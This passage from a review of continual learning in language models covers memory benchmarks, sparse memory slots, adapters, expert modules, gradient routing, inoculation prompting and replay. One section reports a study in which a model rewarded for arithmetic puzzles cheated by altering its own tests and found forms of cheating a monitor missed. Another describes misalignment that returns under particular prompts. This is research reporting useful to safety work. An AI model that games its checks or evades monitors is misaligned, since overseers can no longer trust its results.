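They then divided the gain by the most the system could have gained, which is the highest possible reward minus its reward without experience.

In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about product reviews and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A right answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the queries used, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars, so a system that remembers these details needs fewer queries. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 22.1 out of 40 with experience and 8.2 without, a gain of 13.9 points out of a possible 31.8, or 44%.

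After question 20, the database changes. For example, a new column gives updated prices for electronics products, but the old column stays. A query based on an earlier note still runs and returns an outdated price without an error message.

| What the system kept | Model | Gain on all six tasks | Gain on the database task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 25% |
| Transcript, shortened when long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 44% |
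| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 11% |
| Full transcript | GPT-5.4 | 20% | 24% |
| Automatically extracted memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20% | 36% |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 8% | 19% |
| A playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 9% | 7% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that leaving the whole transcript in the prompt works better than dedicated memory systems. The transcript did better than the notes and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it on average gain and beat it on the database task. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since most systems had only five runs. The database scores also combine questions from before and after the change, so they don't show how well each system handled the change.

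Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep early mistaken beliefs after feedback that their answers were wrong, though they do not report how often. Systems also overreacted to recent results. One system predicted almost no growth in sales of a bed frame in New York because it treated its previous forecast as too high. A round later, it treated the new forecast as too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year.

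Systems sometimes performed worse with notes than with no memory. In poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's standard bet) over 120 hands with no memory of earlier hands, 115 when it kept notes, and 340 when it had the full transcript. The opponent's style changed several times, so notes about an earlier style may have misled the model, especially if they recorded conclusions without the evidence.

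In another case, the notes were useful but the model did not apply them. The system had seen several medical studies that measured different things. When a later study lacked the information needed for 28 of 36 patient groups, the system gave all 28 the same estimate instead of using what it had learned from the earlier studies. *MemoryBench* (2025), which used simulated users, also found that memory systems made poor use of feedback.

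The advantage of full transcripts may not last in longer jobs. The benchmark's tasks involve 12 to 120 problems each, but an assistant that worked for months would produce more text than fits in a prompt.

### Frequent changes, single facts and new skills

Models can lose track of changing facts even when everything they need is in the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called OAKS, in which a model receives a long text in pieces and answers the same questions after each one. The right answer to each question changes 4.7 times on average. When the prompt contained all the text so far, Gemini 3 Pro was right 66% of the time on artificial stories and 76% on novels.

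Retrieving only the most relevant passages made little difference on average across 13 models. It raised a weak 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on the artificial stories from 25% to 32%, but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 66% to 51%. Retrieval was slightly less helpful for the facts that changed most often, perhaps because many passages about the same thing looked relevant. On those facts, the small model did slightly better with MemAgent, a memory system that rewrites its notes after each piece of text, than with retrieval (29% against 27.5%).

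Kim and colleagues also measured how often models changed their answers. When the right answer to a question about the artificial stories changed, models switched to it 38% of the time and wrongly repeated their previous answer 21% of the time. When the right answer stayed the same, they switched to a wrong one 32% of the time. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering reduced its wrong repetitions from 30% to 14% but increased its needless switches to wrong answers from 17% to 28%. Overall accuracy still rose from 43% to 56%.

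*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods of updating a model, inside or outside its weights, on several kinds of change, mostly using a model with 8 billion weights. The methods that did not change the weights included GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE, the playbook method from the previous benchmark. Plain retrieval was not tested.

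When the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn, GEPA quickly improved its financial calculations, but most of the improvement disappeared when the model moved on to biology. SDFT, which changes the weights while training the model to stay close to its own earlier answers, was best at retaining all three subjects. It was the only method to finish with every score at or above its starting point. SDFT also did well at predicting share prices from company reports, where useful patterns were faint and changed slowly. Its accuracy on later years rose from about 50% to about 62%, while GEPA and ACE got worse. But each year's test had only 50 reports, so the random error on a single year would be about seven percentage points.

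For individual facts that changed on Wikipedia, the results depended on how carefully the researchers prepared the data. In the first version of the test, GEPA scored highest on changed facts but lost accuracy on unchanged ones, and SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA's lead may be partly due to the design, since its search for better instructions was rewarded for correct answers about changed facts in the validation set. Many of the supposed changes were only differences in formatting. After the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, most of the loss of accuracy on unchanged facts disappeared, but most methods failed to learn the changed ones. Two methods that trained the weights on the model's own scored attempts did best, raising the score on the last set of changes from 0.17 to about 0.22.

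Written lessons worked better when the model had to learn a procedure. In a test with an email program, each step depended on earlier ones. For example, the model might have to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a message. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step tasks from 32% to 47%. Finetuning a smaller model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success on the same tasks from zero to 40%.

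For a fact like the finance director's name, these studies support keeping a dated note in a store rather than changing the weights. A store is less reliable when the model must combine several notes to answer a question, or recognise that a note is relevant when the question doesn't mention it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that tests both abilities with news, changes to software libraries and users' personal histories. It also tests whether systems replace outdated beliefs, understand indirect references and recognise what they don't know. Both retrieval and training methods failed in systematic ways.

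## Confining an update to part of the weights

A model can look up a fact, such as a director's name, in a store of notes, but it is hard to see how it could look up a skill. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that should improve with experience. Developers probably have to change a model's weights to teach it a skill, which can damage other answers that rely on the same weights. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to confine each change to a small part of the network.

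### Training a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues took a transformer with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of a middle layer with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. For every word-piece, the layer runs four parallel lookups. Each lookup reads only the 32 slots whose keys best match its input and adds up their values, counting closer matches more heavily.

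Finetuning every slot that a new text reads still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues wanted to train only the slots that the new text reads often and other text seldom reads. They borrowed a formula called TF-IDF, which search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score of a slot = (reads of this slot ÷ reads of all slots) × log((*N* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1))

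The reads come from one batch of new text. *N* is the number of batches of ordinary web text used for comparison (1,000 here), and *n* is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot at least once.

Suppose one slot receives 1% of the reads but is also read in 999 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.01 × log(1,001 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.00001. Another slot receives only 0.2% of the reads but is read in just nine ordinary batches. Its score is 0.002 × log(1,001 ÷ 10), or about 0.009, so it ranks far higher. Training then changes the values of only the 500 top-scoring slots, though the others still contribute to the model's answers.

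Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using many paraphrases of each, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions about other facts. Its score fell by 89% after full finetuning, which changes all the weights, and by 71% with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train a small set of added weights. With sparse memory it fell by 11%, although the model learned the new facts equally well.

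Lin and colleagues trained each of the three methods with the procedure that worked best for it, so the procedures differed. When they trained the other two methods with the procedure they had used for sparse memory, those methods forgot less but also learned less. Across many settings, sparse memory forgot less than the others for the same amount of learning.

A single fact involved surprisingly few slots. The model typically read between 100 and 500 of the same slots for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it. For the fact that the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban, there were 477 shared slots, but training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

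### Adding memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues' model had its memory from the start, but most developers begin with a model that has none. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of three layers in an existing 500-million-weight model with memory. This damaged the model, so they trained the new memory on ordinary conversations until the model recovered, and only then taught it new facts.

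The same four researchers later compared two methods, one that replaces those parts and one that keeps them and adds memory alongside (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*). They trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions and checked for forgetting with trivia questions and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

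| Method | New medical questions correct | Trivia questions correct | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory in place of old layers | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Sparse memory beside old layers | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Low-rank adapters | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Added memory caused almost no forgetting, but the model gained only 2.5 percentage points on the medical questions, about half as much as with the other methods. A method that changes the model less would be expected to cause less forgetting, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison at equal learning. The result also depended on how the researchers chose the slots. The sparse-memory figures in the table come from a newer rule, which compares how often the model reads each slot when processing the new text and ordinary text.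 With Lin and colleagues' formula, the model with added memory got 34.6% of the medical questions right, hardly better than before training.

### Modules that developers can add and remove

A low-rank adapter is a simple kind of module. Where an ordinary layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, a layer with an adapter computes

output = *Wx* + *BAx*

Finetuning changes *A* and *B* but not *W*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights, while *A* and *B* might contain 16,000 each. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is in place, it affects how the model processes every input, which is how Gupta and colleagues explain the forgetting in their experiment.

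One solution is to train a separate adapter for each task and switch it on only for that task, but then something has to identify the task. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits one pair at a time. The network only has to choose between two digits if it is told which pair an image comes from. Otherwise it has to choose among all ten, and methods with separate weights for each pair struggle because they need to know the pair to select the right weights.

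Mixture-of-experts models learn this choice through a router, which sets how much each expert contributes, like the gate in psychologists' models of knowledge partitioning. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains one new expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model. Because all the experts learn to work with the same frozen model, developers can later combine them without training them together.

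Training the public model on news without a separate expert raised its score for writing news from 76.0 to 77.7 but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 55.9 to 36.4. A combined model with the public expert and seven others scored 80.7 for writing news and 60.4 for general knowledge. It had 37 billion weights instead of 7 billion, so the separation may not fully explain its higher scores. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

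In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. They added experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a chat model with 7 billion weights. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points, and no other category's score fell by more than half a point.

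Adding the experts lowered the model's chat score from 48.9 to 38.7. Freezing all the shared weights had prevented some experts from learning. With the weights that encode words frozen, for example, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own task instead of 46.4. Morrison and colleagues therefore let later training change the shared weights and averaged the different versions afterwards, so the experts weren't fully separate. Changing and averaging the shared weights may have damaged chat, but the new data probably contributed too, since a single model retrained on all the subjects scored only 43.2.

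Adding modules also makes a model larger and the original model harder to improve. The combined model did nearly as well using four of its five experts for each word-piece, but its average score fell from 49.1 to 36.8 when it used three. To improve the original chat model, developers would have to retrain every expert.

### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

Developers can also create a module inside a network while they train it. In gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, they decide which training examples may change which weights:

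change in a weight = mask × the change that ordinary training would make

In the simplest version, the mask is 1 for each weight the example may change and 0 for the others. The whole network still helps produce the answer.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that whenever the next word was "California", learning could affect only one number in the internal activity of certain layers. That number also came to represent related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted learning for those words. They call this absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, unlabelled examples on that subject tend to change the same part, so developers don't need to label every relevant example.

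In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge escapes into the rest of the weights. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, directed the updates from the Spanish text to a small set of weights, and then set those weights to zero. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million word-pieces, unlabelled. With the Spanish weights zeroed, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 word-pieces of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Less escaped in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

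They then did the same with biology in a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. After they removed the biology weights, the model predicted biology articles worse than models that had never trained on articles labelled as biology. Those models had still learned some biology from articles on other subjects. Relearning the biology took 350 steps of finetuning, compared with 50 after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. The separation made training on other subjects about 5% less efficient. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted text, so it is unclear how much practical ability the removal took away.

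The technique can also isolate unintended behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights by rewarding it for solving arithmetic puzzles in code. The model also had to return the test that checked its solution, so it could cheat by altering the test. A monitor caught only one form of cheating. When the researchers penalised that form, the model learned another and used it in about 26% of its attempts.

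Ward and colleagues instead added two adapters and let the examples that the monitor flagged change only one of them. By the end of training, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. When they removed the adapter trained on the flagged examples, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they did not restrict which adapter the flagged examples could change, removing the same adapter left cheating at about 22%. They used a second set of programming problems, on which cheating was impossible, to train the remaining adapter to work alone.

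*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes combining routing with a mixture of experts. Training on text about a hazardous subject would change only certain experts, and the model would never use those experts for general text. Hazardous knowledge already in the other experts should then fade, because nothing in their training would maintain it.

### Tying a trait to a cue

Developers can separate what a model learns without giving it separate weights, by training it to show a trait only when a cue is present. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction during training, the model then used both Spanish and capitals for other questions. When the researchers began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish"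 and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English but often still used capitals.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because it already makes Spanish answers likely. Training changes weights in proportion to the model's error, and the model makes little error on answers it already rates as likely. To test this, they trained a smaller model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice". After that training, but not before it, the sentence could keep the model from learning to use capitals generally.

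The same method reduced emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow material such as insecure code. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. The models then gave far fewer misaligned answers when the instruction was absent, but they still wrote insecure code. Training seems to change the model's general character less because the instruction already accounts for the malicious behaviour in the examples.

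The instruction's wording has to match the trait. An instruction that resembled an effective one but did not mention faulty code had no benefit. A separate paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes training that favoured playful, brief answers. When the model was instructed to be brief during training, it became almost as playful as it would have without the instruction but picked up almost none of the brevity. In one case the instruction made the model show more of a trait than the training favoured, and training then seemed to push the model away from that trait.

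The trait remains in the model, and other cues can bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes finetuning that led models to identify as Adolf Hitler. Models trained with a suitable instruction never did so without a prompt, but did so 90% of the time when the instruction was restored. Without a prompt, they gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without the instruction. Their rate rose to 13% with certain other prompts. In a version with a different instruction, prompts that increased misalignment included "Adopt a HHH LLM character", where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless.

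The cue therefore does not act as a precise condition. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts revive a trait more strongly when they produce internal activity closer to that produced by the original instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers invented a new word for the cue, but related prompts without the word still increased misalignment. Even a prompt that negated the original instruction often did so.

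Firefighters who relied on the label "back-burn" to predict a fire also tied knowledge to a cue, but their label had a fixed meaning in their work. Here a developer can't list in advance all the prompts that will act as the cue. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible remedy in which developers restore the instruction and train the model to answer as it would have if the instruction were absent.

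### Protecting knowledge in shared weights

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Morrison and colleagues tested replay by training each expert with and without some of the general examples used to train the original model to chat.

| Expert | Score on its own subject: new data only | With general data | Score on chat: new data only | With general data |
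|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.6 | 41.9 | 15.7 | 40.9 |
| Code | 50.0 | 49.3 | 26.4 | 40.1 |
| Tool use | 44.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 39.3 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 | 19.8 | 38.1 |

Each expert worked beside a frozen copy of the original model's expert, but training only on the new subject still ruined the model's ability to chat. Replay prevented most of this damage, with little or no loss of performance on the new subject, so these modules' success depended partly on replay.

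Replay requires the old data, which a developer may not have or may not be allowed to keep. It also becomes more expensive as the model learns more, because there is more to rehearse. Penalties on changing important weights avoid both problems. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. Training minimises

error on the new task + strength × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

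where the sum covers all the weights, and a weight is important if changing it would disturb the old answers.

In the two-weight network where training on question B spoiled the answer to question A, the weights start at 4 and 3. A has the inputs (1, 0) and the answer 4, and B has the inputs (0.8, 0.6) and a new answer of 10. Only the first weight is important for A, because A's second input is 0. A strong penalty on changing that weight keeps it at 4, and training raises the second to about 11.3. The network then gives 10 for B and still gives 4 for A.

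The method works less well when old answers depend on combinations of weights. If A had the inputs (1, 1), training could raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount without changing the answer to A. The penalty would still discourage this, because it treats each weight separately. Penalties also accumulate as the network learns more tasks, making it less able to learn new ones. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, methods of this kind failed when the network had to choose among all the categories it had learned, and making the network larger did not help.

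A model can also generate its own examples for replay, so developers don't have to keep the old data. Smith and colleagues built a system that did this and also stored a few real examples. It recognised 98.3% of handwritten digits after learning them two at a time, but only 29.3% of images from 100 categories learned in stages. For the images, the network had to generate representations of much more complicated pictures, and errors in these can build up from stage to stage.

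Language models are already good at generating text, so training them on their own outputs may work better. SDFT, the method that best retained three unrelated subjects, relies on the model's own earlier answers. A model trained this way can preserve its old mistakes because its earlier answers serve as the standard.

Shared weights remain competitive if a developer still has all the old data. Morrison and colleagues' combined model averaged 49.1 over seven categories, compared with 45.3 for a model that learned the new subjects in sequence. A single model retrained on everything, including the large amounts of text on each subject from the earlier training stage, averaged 50.5. The main advantage of modules was that developers could update one subject without repeating the training for the rest.

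### Whether an isolated fact reaches its consequences

If an update is confined to part of the weights so that it cannot damage a model's other knowledge, it may also be unable to correct that knowledge. For example, if training stores a woman's new Japanese citizenship in only a few weights, the model may not use those weights when it answers a question about her head of state.

Lin and colleagues state that training with their method can improve the answer to a question only if the model reads at least one of the changed slots when answering it. A question about the woman's head of state mentions her, so the model would probably read some of them. The memory is in layer 12 of 22, which may be early enough for later layers to look up the Japanese leader. But a request for a list of famous Japanese citizens doesn't mention her, and the model might read none of the changed slots. The selection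 formula could make this more likely, because a slot that the model reads for many texts about Japan would get a lower score than one specific to the woman, and so would be more likely to stay frozen.

Lin and colleagues asked direct questions about the new facts and used unrelated tests to check for damage, but they did not test conclusions that follow from those facts. Gupta and colleagues used new questions from the same medical exam. Answering these requires some generalisation, but not reasoning from a particular changed fact to its consequences.

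Two studies of finetuning measured both whether old knowledge survived and whether a new fact spread to the answers that depend on it. In Hase and colleagues' artificial world, finetuning preserved unrelated answers but correctly changed almost none of the dependent ones. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ordinary finetuning did badly at both, and a method that put the new fact in a form the later layers could use improved both. So protecting old knowledge and spreading a new fact need not conflict. But the study compared this method with other ways of finetuning, not with memory slots or removable experts.

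Experiments with expert modules provide indirect evidence. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, the better code expert raised the mathematics score by 3.0 points when paired only with the original model's expert. In the combined model, which also had a mathematics expert, switching to the better code expert lowered the mathematics score by 0.4 points, so the benefit did not carry over. However, the combined model already scored about 56 in mathematics, compared with 24 for the smaller model, so it had less to gain from code.

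Shi and colleagues found signs that knowledge from separate experts can combine. On college entrance and similar exams, the public model scored 39.9, the best model trained on a single additional source scored 42.0, and the combined model scored 45.1. The router can choose different experts at different layers, so one answer can draw on several of them. The exams test broad abilities, so the higher score could come from better handling of separate questions rather than from putting two facts together.

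A model can also use knowledge confined to certain weights to understand other subjects. After Shilov and colleagues removed the biology weights, their model was worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained normally. It may have used the biology weights to understand those subjects, or some knowledge of medicine may have been stored in the biology weights and deleted with them.

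To settle the question, researchers could teach the same linked facts by full finetuning, adapters, sparse memory and separate experts, training each model until it recalled the same number of facts. They would then compare how many answers that depend on those facts had changed correctly and how many unrelated answers had stayed the same. Isolation would have a drawback if it produced fewer correct dependent answers than full finetuning. The difference may be small, because full finetuning already fails to update most of them.
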